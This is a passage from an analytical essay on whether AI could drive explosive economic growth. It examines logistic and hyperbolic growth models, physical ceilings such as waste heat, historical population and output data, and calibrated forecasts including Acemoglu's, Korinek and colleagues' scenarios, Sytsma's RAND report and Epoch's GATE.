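Adding waves can make growth accelerate for a time, because a new, faster wave makes up a growing share of the total. With the fitted parameters, growth in the number of systems rises from about 5% a year in 1990 to 15% in 2017, then falls to 12% in 2023. The growth rate can never exceed the q of the fastest wave. If the waves are multiplied instead, growth can't accelerate even temporarily, because the total growth rate is then the sum of the waves' growth rates, which are all falling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves that such a product grows exponentially before the first wave reaches its midpoint and levels off after the last wave reaches its midpoint.

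Growth keeps accelerating only if each wave is faster than the one before. Heylighen mentions a model of this kind, Coren's "logistic escalation". Suppose that every wave multiplies output by ten and the first takes 50 years. If each later wave takes half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many waves fit into a century. If every wave takes 50 years, average growth stays at 4.7% a year, so the acceleration comes from the durations the modeller chose.

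An economic account of the waves would make that choice easier to defend, and the essay *The Industrial Explosion* offers one. AI first directs human manual workers, making them about as productive as today's best workers or more so. This enlarges the physical economy by a moderate factor and then levels off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Demand for more physical labour could then drive the development of robots. In this account, the ceiling on one wave helps to start the next, and a modeller can look for evidence on each ceiling separately.

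### A logistic curve for automation

A logistic curve may also describe the share of tasks that AI does in an ordinary Cobb-Douglas model. Suppose people do 60% of tasks today, AI eventually takes over a fraction F of these, and productivity grows by 1% a year. Long-run output growth is 1%/(0.6(1−F)) a year, which reaches 16.7% at F = 0.9.

Most of the increase in growth comes late. If F is rising toward 0.9, the midpoint of the curve corresponds to a long-run growth rate of only 3%. Capital would also need decades to catch up with so much automation, and until then actual growth would stay below the long-run rate. Growth depends most on where the curve ends, which can't be determined from early adoption data.

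If the logistic curve levels off at 100%, AI gets ever closer to doing every task but never does them all. The economy then approaches one in which AI workers are perfect substitutes for human workers, so the logistic curve alone cannot produce a singularity.

Published models of AGI tend to use curves other than the logistic. In one scenario of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Suh, the share of tasks left to people falls by a constant percentage a year, as it does late in a logistic curve that ends at 100%. In their AGI scenarios, the automated share rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after 20 years, or after 5 in the aggressive version, whereas a logistic curve would approach 100% without ever reaching it. In *GATE* (2025), the set of automated tasks depends on computing and algorithms, and economic growth feeds back into AI investment.

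### Logistic inputs and a different production function

A more radical proposal would change the production function itself. Smirnov and Wang (2024) argue in *The Cobb-Douglas Production Function and the Old Bowley's Law* that the Cobb-Douglas function follows from exponential growth. If output, capital and labour all grow exponentially, eliminating time from their three growth equations leaves a Cobb-Douglas relation between them.

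Many pairs of exponents can fit the same growth rates. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 2%, any capital exponent α and labour exponent β that satisfy 4α + 2β = 3 fit exactly. If we assume constant returns to scale, both exponents are 0.5, but 0.25 for capital and 1 for labour fit the data just as well.

In an earlier paper, Smirnov and Wang (2018), in *In search of a new economic model determined by logistic growth*, replace the exponential curves for capital and labour with logistic ones, because the planet's resources are limited. Let N_K, N_L and N_Y be the ceilings on capital, labour and output. For each of the three, the ratio of the current level to the remaining room grows exponentially, so eliminating time now gives

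Y/(N_Y − Y) = C [K/(N_K − K)]^α [L/(N_L − L)]^β

where C is a constant. Far below all the ceilings, this is nearly the Cobb-Douglas function. Closer to them, labour's share of income is no longer constant but equals β(1 − Y/N_Y)/(1 − L/N_L). It falls if output approaches its ceiling faster than labour does. Smirnov and Wang use the logistic model to explain why the wage share, which was stable for much of the twentieth century, has not stayed constant in data from after 1960.

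The function may summarise the past well, but it implies strange things about AGI. With all three ceilings at 10, both exponents at 0.5 and C at 1, 5 units of capital and 1 of labour produce an output of 2.5. If AGI raises the ceiling on capital to 100 while the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, output falls to 0.7. Returns to capital are also odd near its ceiling. With the ceiling still at 10, increasing capital from 9 to 9.9 raises output by 54%, compared with 5% under the Cobb-Douglas function.

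These results arise because the function describes how three quantities moved together along one historical path. A production function has to give output for inputs the economy has never used, and an AGI model relies on this. Anyone using the logistic version would have to re-estimate C whenever a ceiling moved, and would have no data to do it with.

### What could set the ceiling

Physical limits are easiest to calculate for energy. Trammell and Korinek's comparison with sunlight implies that energy use could rise at least 5,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth's surface. Waste heat would become a problem sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space.

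*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat raises the earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so going from today's 288 K to 373 K takes (373/288)^4, or 2.8 times as much heat. The earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. For waste heat to supply the increase, energy use would have to rise about 11,000-fold. This would take about 940 years at 1% annual growth, 315 years at 3% and 35 years at 30%.

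*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reaches a similar figure for an earth-like planet, which would lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. The tolerable limit is much lower than boiling. By the same formula, waste heat alone would warm the surface by 3°C once energy use rose about 260-fold, and sooner if warmer air trapped more heat by holding more water vapour. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that level in 21 years.

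*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* argues that technological efficiency cannot bypass this limit. That is true of energy use, but efficiency can raise the ceiling on output. If the economy produced ten times as much per unit of energy, that ceiling would be ten times as high. Solar power also adds little new heat when it uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

Fixed land limits output more when other inputs can't easily replace it. In a Cobb-Douglas function, it slows growth but sets no ceiling. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output has a ceiling, given by the CES formula. Suppose that land and other natural resources earn 5% of income. With unlimited amounts of every other input, output could rise at most 20-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 160,000-fold if it is 0.8.

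The next table applies these ceilings to the feedback equation, assuming h = 0.5, 3% growth today and fixed output per unit of energy.

| What sets the ceiling | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's output | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|
| Land and resources, elasticity 0.5 | 20 | 5% |
| Waste heat that warms the surface by 3°C | 260 | 19% |
| Energy use equal to sunlight at the surface | 5,000 | 82% |
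| Waste heat that boils water | 11,000 | 121% |
| Land and resources, elasticity 0.8 | 160,000 | 460% |

The laws of physics allow explosive growth unless people require the planet to stay cool or natural resources are hard to replace. The elasticity of substitution for land affects the outcome more than any of the energy limits, and it is much less certain.

The logistic equation fits materials badly because a mine limits the total amount people can ever extract, not the amount they use each year. A deposit that would last 200 years at today's rate of use would last 66 years if use grew by 3% a year, and 16 years if it grew by 30%. With recycling, the limit applies to the total amount in use at any one time, which is closer to what M represents.

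Some physical constraints belong in q instead of M. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) considers how fast chip fabrication, electricity supply and data-transfer bandwidth can grow. It also shows that capital can grow at most exponentially in the long run if firms must pay for financing and can borrow only a limited multiple of their capital. An economy short of electricians and chip factories may be unable to accelerate even when it is far from its ceiling.

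### Why early data cannot identify the ceiling

In a logistic model, an economy at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of q, the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. If q is 3%, the economy grows at 2.97%. Thirty years later, output has reached about 2.4% of the ceiling and growth has slowed to 2.93%. No statistical method could detect a change of 0.04 percentage points, because ordinary recessions move growth by whole percentage points.

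Feedback makes peak growth even harder to predict from early data. In the earlier table with h = 0.5, ceilings of 100 and 10,000 times today's output give growth of 5.3% and 5.5% after 30 years, but peak growth of 12% and 115%. Even an analyst who knew q and h exactly would learn very little about the peak from 30 years of accelerating growth.

METR found that AI's time horizon had been growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the same data for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, 6 June 2025, had already passed, so progress might soon level off. Ge and colleagues stress that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

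Ge and colleagues' curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons are by far the longest, whereas fitting the logarithm gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable.

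AI models passed the logistic curve's apparent ceiling in less than a year. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, here June 2025, so the fitted ceiling is twice the fitted horizon for that date. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts its horizon at 214 minutes, so the ceiling should be around seven hours at most. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, a model whose horizon METR puts at 16 hours or more. This does not prove that growth is exponential, since a logistic curve with a higher ceiling would fit the new data too, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

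Even the existence of a ceiling may come from the choice of equation. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, describe world population H by

dH/dt = rH exp(−4.13 H/10^10)

When the population H is small, the exponential is close to 1 − 4.13 H/10^10, and the equation becomes logistic with a ceiling of 10^10/4.13, or 2.4 billion people. The world already has more than 8 billion people, so this approximation no longer applies. The full equation has no ceiling, because growth keeps slowing but never stops. It matches the United Nations projection for 2025 to 2050 to within about 13 million people.

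Zaccone and colleagues use the same type of equation for robots that help to build more robots, but in their model the parameter in the exponent can be positive, which makes growth per robot rise with the number of robots. The sign of this parameter determines whether the robot population's growth slows down or speeds up. They say that no production data yet exist to estimate how robots' productivity depends on their number.

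## Testing the model against the historical growth record

Nobody has data on robots that build robots, but the human population and its stock of ideas have been growing for thousands of years. If a larger population has more ideas, and better technology feeds a larger population, growth should have sped up as the population grew. It should also have stopped speeding up once extra output no longer led to extra people. AI workers could restore that link, because an economy could use extra output to make more AI workers, as it once used extra food to support more people. Both sides of the debate about AGI and growth therefore argue over the distant past.

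### A date for infinite population

In the logistic equation, growth per person falls as the population gets larger. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed the opposite for human beings, on the grounds that people can communicate and so join forces against nature. They let the population's growth rate rise with its size, which leads to

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where N is world population, t is the year and t0 is the year in which population becomes infinite. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit has K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The title of the paper turns this into Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k, or about 2, and the typical error is only 7%.

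The date is now about five weeks away. For early October 2026 the equation gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion. The forecast was still close in 1990, when the world had 5.3 billion people and the equation gives 5.0 billion. But growth was already too slow, averaging 1.8% a year in the 1980s when the equation required 2.4%. Growth rates are therefore the first thing to check when testing a model of accelerating growth, because the level can stay close to its predicted path for years after the rate has diverged.

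*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* tests the equation on 206 data points by checking whether the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line. It finds that the equation describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, with a singularity in 2026, and that a different pattern has held for the last six decades. The data are smoothed from scattered sources, which makes any simple curve fit better. For most of the time before the industrial era, the data look less like steady acceleration, with long stretches of roughly exponential growth, a jump in the growth rate around 5500 BCE, and more than 500 years in antiquity when population hardly changed.

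### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic theory behind their equation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplies one. Output in his simplest version is

Y = A N^α T^(1−α)

where T is land, which is fixed, and α is the exponent on labour (not on capital, as in the running example). Whenever technology A improves, people have more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence. Population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, so A grows at a rate proportional to N. Putting the two together makes the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

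dN/dt = (constant) × N²

Kremer tests the model on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. Across 37 periods, annual population growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted growth rate at zero population is indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts. Applying the formula for t* to this regression, starting from the 1990 population, also gives a singularity in about 2026. Kremer does not forecast one, because he expects population growth to fall as incomes rise.

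Estimating the growth exponent from the data, instead of fixing it at 2, gives values from about 1.9 to 2.4, depending on the years included and their weights.

His second test avoids long time series. Rising seas separated some regions of the world at the end of the last ice age, and those regions had no technological contact until about 1500. If population drives invention, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology. According to Davidson, five such regions rank in exactly the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of a perfect match at random is 1 in 120. Davidson notes that the ranking may partly reflect Eurasia having better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

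Kremer's model can also accommodate diminishing returns to research. With capital included, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power

1 − (land's share of income) × (1−φ)

With 1−φ at 3.1, as in the running example, a land share of 10% makes this power 0.69, so the growth exponent is 1.69 and growth accelerates strongly. A land share of one third, which Kremer calls generous, makes the power slightly negative, so growth doesn't accelerate. Past acceleration is therefore compatible with research returns as poor as today's only if land's share was fairly small.

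### Roodman's random shocks

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies output instead of population. Its series for gross world product (GWP) rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. A simple power law fits the series closely. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a growth exponent of about 1.56.

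Roodman adds random shocks to the growth equation to account for events such as plagues and wars. Each shock has a lasting effect because it changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts, so a lucky early century can make later growth happen sooner. In one simulated history, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

Starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted model puts the median date of the singularity at 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, and individual simulated paths vary more widely. The model's chance of never reaching a singularity is 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but it did not. This probability assumes that the model is right, which is in doubt.

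Roodman then tests the model by fitting it only to data up to a given date, simulating the next period many times, and finding the percentile of the simulations at which actual output falls. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile, so the economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history suggested. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year, whereas the smooth power law implies growth of 6.4% by 2019.

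### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation is that higher output stopped leading to a larger population. Since about 1880, families in the richer countries have had fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas still raise output, but the extra output now makes people richer without adding to the number of potential inventors.

Kremer shows how his model could lead to this change. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income per person gradually rises above subsistence, and faster technological progress widens the gap. Once people are rich enough to want smaller families, population growth slows and income rises faster still. The acceleration therefore ends because it makes people richer, without famine or any physical limit.

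The dates fit the model fairly well. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1900. World output kept accelerating until about 1960, which Davidson attributes to poorer countries catching up. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in the 1960s.

Falling fertility does not explain the whole slowdown, though. In *Models of the World human population growth*, Golosovsky (2018) examines a model in which education lowers birth rates. The model reproduces the slowdown in population growth, but it predicts that output above subsistence will keep growing at a constant rate. In his data, the growth of that surplus also peaked in the 1960s and then fell. Diminishing returns to research could account for the difference.

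### Davidson's argument and his 10%

Davidson combines these points to argue that AI-driven explosive growth should be taken seriously. Models in which more output leads to more people explain both why growth accelerated before 1880 and why that acceleration ended. If AI can replace people in both producing goods and doing research, more output will again lead to more researchers, and by default he expects growth to accelerate again.

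For readers who distrust all such models, he also argues that growth has risen so much before that it could rise again for reasons nobody has yet understood. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. This history supports keeping an open mind about another rise, but it doesn't support any particular date. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so if the third had been shorter in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

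In a companion post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts the probability of AI driving explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He gets this figure by multiplying the probability that human-level AI arrives early enough (more than 30%) by the probability that 30% growth then follows (more than one third). He gives at least a 25% probability to the opposite outcome, in which the world economy is doubling about every 50 years by 2100.

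History bears only on the second factor. Someone who is now almost certain that human-level AI will arrive in time, but accepts Davidson's one third, should put the probability at about one third instead of 10%. The economists in the survey he cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth in income per person up to 2100 would stay below 5% a year. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth data and did not mention advanced AI.

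### How much of the early data is guesswork

Roodman calculated his figure for 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400. The population historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates most of this literature uses, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer relied on three figures from Edward Deevey that, as Hanson (2000) complains, were unsourced and never peer-reviewed.

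Kremer replies that random errors should hide the pattern, not create it. If historians underestimate the population in some year, growth from that year to the next looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with high growth, the opposite of what his model predicts. He also finds the pattern in three other data sets. His reply works only if the errors are independent, but historians often build on one another's figures. The economist Brad De Long warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement between population estimates does not make them correct.

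Fitting the model to output instead of population adds little independent evidence about early history. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early output series is largely the population series multiplied by a constant, and it relies on the same guesses.

Growth was tiny in prehistory and is much faster now, and even large errors in the early data would not change that conclusion. However, the early data cannot be used to determine the shape of the path between the two.

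### A smooth curve or a few jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) argues that world output grew at a few steady rates, with a jump from each rate to the next. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. This version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola.

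The comparison makes Hanson's model of jumps in growth look better than it should, because the model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three. Hanson's model also predicts poorly. Fitted only to data from before 1700, it predicts that output would grow by about 8% over the following century, but population alone grew by 48%. The Industrial Revolution was unlikely under Roodman's model, but that model at least allowed for something like it.

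The philosopher David Thorstad goes further and denies that accelerating growth was ever the norm. He holds that the fastest sustained growth has been exponential, and that history consists of shifts from slower to faster growth modes, but the growth rate did not rise within any of them.

Kremer's population table shows no acceleration over the 5,600 years before 1600. Growth averaged 0.08% a year from 4000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.07% from then until 1600. After 1650, population growth accelerated for three centuries, from 0.2% a year to 2.0% in the 1960s, rising in all but one of the periods in between. Davidson accepts that one slow jump in the growth rate could produce the same figures.

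*A note on historical economic growth* points out that a history of jumps in the growth rate would not rule out another one. Hanson extrapolates that if the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to three weeks. He bases this on only three past jumps, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting bands.

Jumps in the historical growth rate weaken the argument that a feedback loop between output and research makes growth accelerate. If particular events, such as the invention of farming, caused the jumps, then history is not evidence for the loop, and the case for super-exponential growth from AGI rests on the production and research equations alone.

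### More researchers without faster growth

The leading economies have grown at a steady rate for more than a century while their number of researchers multiplied. This seems to contradict models in which more researchers mean faster progress. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson answers that models with diminishing returns to research predict steady growth in these conditions, and that the same models still predict accelerating growth if extra output creates extra researchers.

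The answer is sound, but the falling research productivity that explains steady growth also weakens the feedback loop that AI would restart. This is why automating research alone does not make growth accelerate in the running example. The historical loop was stronger because extra people farmed as well as coming up with ideas. AI would have to do both too, taking over most production as well as research.

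### What would separate the explanations

The competing accounts disagree about growth today, as well as about the past.

| Account of history | Growth it implies around 2020 | What it implies for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth power law, from Roodman's fit | 6.4% in 2019 | Growth accelerates with or without it |
| Exponential modes, in Hanson's preferred version | About 5.5%, rising slowly towards 11% | It might start a new mode, at an unknown date |
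| Feedback loop that falling fertility broke | Steady or slowing | Growth accelerates once output pays for AI workers who replace people |

Average growth of 3.7% between 2000 and 2019 counts against the first two. The third fits better, but it was devised when the slowdown was already known, so the fit is weak evidence. Better estimates of population between 4000 BCE and 1500 would test it properly, because the feedback loop was intact throughout and growth should have risen. Growth did not rise in Kremer's figures, and those who favour the feedback loop have to attribute this to plagues, the fall of empires or bad data.

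The smooth power law predicts world growth of 8.1% in 2025 and 8.5% in 2026. Actual growth in 2025 was far lower, and full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. Output figures for these two years provide almost no test of the broken loop, which predicts ordinary growth until AI replaces people across most of the economy. Even if the loop had closed at the start of 2025, with growth at 3% and an exponent of 1.56, growth would have reached only 3.1% two years later, a much smaller change than an ordinary recession or recovery causes.

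Productivity figures are a better place to look for early effects, provided that they separate efficiency from investment. Building data centres raises GDP during construction, whether or not anybody becomes more productive by using them. Total factor productivity avoids this problem, but statisticians revise it for years, and it rises and falls with the business cycle. One good year would be equally consistent with a one-time rise in the level of productivity and with the start of an acceleration. Telling them apart would take several years in which productivity growth itself kept rising, along with evidence that AI was doing a growing share of the work. Most of the executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite were not yet seeing even a one-time rise.

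## Reading the results of calibrated models

Productivity data can't yet show which growth model is right. Published forecasts therefore come from calibrated models, whose builders choose the parameters to match measured data or stated assumptions. The results run from about 1% of extra output over a decade to growth of 18% a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, but the headline figures also measure different things. Some are levels of output and others are growth rates, which may be for a single year or averaged over many simulations.

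Five models cover most of the range of estimates. The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, traces three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them completely. The other two are Korinek and Suh's scenarios and Epoch AI's *GATE*, a simulation whose settings users can change.

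| Model | How AI enters | How far it replaces people | Does research feed back? | What limits growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Lowers the cost of some tasks | Only in tasks that recent AI can do | No | Few tasks, modest savings | Output 1.0–1.6% higher after ten years, a single rise |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Does cognitive tasks or helps with them | In 27% of people's tasks by 2030 | Weakly | Physical tasks, supply of capital | 15.4% growth in the last year, still rising |
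| Sytsma, Agent World | Agents join the workforce and research | Completely, given enough computing power | Yes | Computing power and the number of agents it can run | 3.8 points faster than Tool World on average; some simulations accelerate sharply |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Capital takes over tasks | Completely, after 5 or 20 years | Only in an extension | Saving and the productivity of capital | Growth rises to a steady 18% in one scenario |
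| *GATE* | Computing power automates tasks | Completely, above a threshold | Yes, for chips and software | Heat, efficiency limits, fixed resources | Depends on the settings; growth can accelerate, then has to slow |

### How the low and high estimates differ

Acemoglu's method adds up cost savings. If a task accounts for 1% of spending and AI makes it 30% cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.3%. Korinek and colleagues use the same method as a first approximation:

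rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of people's tasks that AI can affect, and d is how often people use AI for those tasks. The last factor, a, is the saving from each use, expressed as a logarithm.

In the modest scenario, the three factors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in 2030, which gives a gain of 0.7%. In the extreme scenario they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 14% (13% in the exact solution). Each factor is at most three times as large as in the modest scenario, but together they make the gain 20 times as large. A reader who doubts the extreme scenario can therefore check which of the three is too high, since moderately lowering all of them would remove most of the effect.

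Sytsma quotes Acemoglu's estimate as 0.10–0.16 percentage points of extra growth over a decade. This is presumably a yearly figure, which would make output 1.0–1.6% higher after ten years. Korinek and colleagues describe their own modest result, GDP 1.6% higher by 2030, as only slightly above Acemoglu's. In such estimates, output rises once, and growth returns to its old rate after firms finish adopting the technology.

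*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between low and high estimates largely to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not, and adds that the low estimates account only for recent AI models. In the formula above, however, adoption accounts for slightly more of the gap than the range of tasks AI can affect. Two forecasters who agree about AGI could still differ threefold on how much people will use it by 2030.

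### Whether growth of 15% would last

The extreme scenario's 15.4% growth rate is for the twelve months to the start of 2030, where the model stops. It is a logarithmic rate, equal to 16.6% with annual compounding, which is well below Davidson's 30% threshold. Korinek and colleagues calculate how quickly incomes would double "if this rate were sustained". The interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, omits that condition and describes an economy that doubles every 4.5 years.

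We can extend the paper's curves so that the share of tasks AI can affect rises along a logistic curve towards 62%, which is all cognitive work. Adoption follows another logistic curve towards 100%, and the saving per task rises in a straight line. If we assume for simplicity that displaced workers find new jobs at once, growth is about 20% in the year to 2030, peaks at 22% or 23% a year later, and falls to roughly 10% by 2035. By then AI does nearly all cognitive work, while people still do the physical work. On these assumptions, the 15.4% comes before the peak of a temporary surge in growth.

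The acceleration before 2030 is also an assumption, because it comes from the three curves. If the curves stayed flat, growth would drop back to about 2%. Research adds little in this model. It receives a share of GDP, so a third more GDP means a third more research, but a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6% larger than without AI. In the long run, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises output by about 1%, so the loop gain is also about 0.35. Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot produce a singularity.

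The model's results leave out any effect of research on AI itself. A user who expects AI to improve itself has to enter that effect by hand, as a larger saving per task. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek also co-authored the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which lets AI improve software and chips and reaches a singularity within six years. That the same economist worked on both shows how much the results depend on the choice of model.

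### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. 52% expect AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39% expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% think it will never make one.

Korinek and colleagues calculated growth rates by putting each person's survey answers about capability, adoption, time savings, automation and job searches into their model, since the survey had no question about growth. For the 3,259 people who answered everything, the median growth rate in the year to 2030 is 5.3%, and the middle half of the results falls between 3% and 10%. These figures depend on the model as well as on the public's answers. For example, expecting AI to make great discoveries adds almost nothing to a person's growth figure, because the model's research channel is so weak.

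### The investment that fast growth needs

A simple calculation helps to check any of these results. An economy that grows at rate g, and whose capital wears out at rate δ, has to invest a share of its output equal to

(g + δ) × K/Y

where K/Y is the value of its capital in years of output, if that ratio stays constant. Korinek and colleagues use a K/Y of 3.5 and depreciation of 5% for the economy without AI. Growth of 2% then takes 24.5% of output. Growth of 18% takes 80%, and growth of 30% takes 122%, which is impossible without money from abroad. Any model of lasting explosive growth therefore has to make capital much more productive than it is today.

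In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital ends up doing every task, output becomes proportional to capital, and growth settles at a constant rate. If that rate is 18%, a reader can check how much output the model gets from each unit of capital. At today's ratio of output to capital, people would have to live on a fifth of what they produce to sustain that growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a dollar invested in machines and AI workers, at $15,000 per worker, yields about $1.50 of output a year.

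In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the ratio of capital to output rises to about 4.1. Capital in 2030 is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The difference is about $66 trillion, roughly half of what the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. Adding ordinary investment brings the total to about three quarters of that output. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance, and they acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend this by arguing that much of the new capital is computing hardware, which a world market finances and firms can build in a year or two.

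The sensitivity test shows how much the results depend on the response of capital, which is the percentage by which capital grows when its rental price rises by 1%. The figures are for the extreme scenario.

| Response of capital | Capital in 2030, above the path without AI | GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | Average wage, relative to the path without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 21% | −9% |
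| 3 (the main case) | 56% | 32% | +10% |
| 6 | 67% | 37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 43% | +30% |

Without extra capital, GDP in the model is only about 5% higher, even if nobody is unemployed. AI makes the investment worthwhile, but most of the growth comes from the added capital. Tracking investment as well as AI capability could therefore help show whether the United States is on the extreme path.

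### What an average can hide

Sytsma runs his model many times from 2025 to 2045, drawing the parameters at random. In the Tool World scenario, AI raises the productivity of workers and researchers, but population growth still limits their number. In the Agent World scenario, AI systems do the work themselves, including research, and the economy can make more of them. Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

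The report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. None of these figures follows from the average difference in growth. An extra 3.8 percentage points a year for twenty years makes an economy about 2.1 times as large, and an extra 2.6 points makes it 1.7 times as large. The report's figures presumably average the final sizes, and a few simulations in which Agent World is several orders of magnitude larger pull that average up. The typical result would then be 1.7 times.

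These averages combine two kinds of economy. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. Where agents make up less, the advantage is much smaller, and in about 2% of simulations Tool World grows faster because agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Which kind of economy appears depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing. Sytsma describes Agent World's average growth of 4–6% a year as in line with other forecasts, but few individual simulations may grow at close to 5%. The share of simulations in which agents take over research would be more informative.

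### GATE, from computing power to output

*GATE* models the whole chain from investment to automation and back. It is the most detailed of the five on the engineering side.

The chain starts with spending on chips. At the prices in the paper, a leading chip costs about $30,000 and performs 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 per dollar. Buying many at once costs more, because factories and suppliers can expand only so fast. If z is the yearly addition to the stock of computing as a fraction of that stock, spending per chip rises by a factor of

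((1 + az)^χ − 1)/(χaz)

where a and χ set how steep the extra cost is. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding 30% to the stock in a year costs a third more per chip, doubling it costs 2.3 times as much, and adding nine times the existing stock costs 37 times as much. The stock also loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence.

Research then makes chips and software more efficient. The equations have the same form as Jones's, with spending in place of researchers. GATE's φ corresponds to 1−φ in Jones's equation, so a positive value means progress gets harder. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. Effective compute is usable chips multiplied by software efficiency.

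The third step divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The two can partly replace each other. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much compute on each task improves a model's abilities as much as ten times as much training.

Automation depends on the size of the largest training run, adjusted for this effect. Users choose T, the amount of effective compute at which AI can do all tasks, and a "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases between the first significant automation and T. Each of these increases automates the same number of tasks. For example, if AI does 10% of tasks at first and the gap is six, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, and AI can do 55% of tasks halfway through. GATE doesn't distinguish cognitive tasks from physical ones, so AI that reaches T can do more than AGI as defined here requires.

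In the model, output comes from AI and human labour, ordinary capital and, if the user wants, a fixed resource such as land. The model assumes a planner who knows the future and divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's long-run welfare. A larger economy can pay for more computing, which automates more tasks and raises output further.

### Changing GATE's settings

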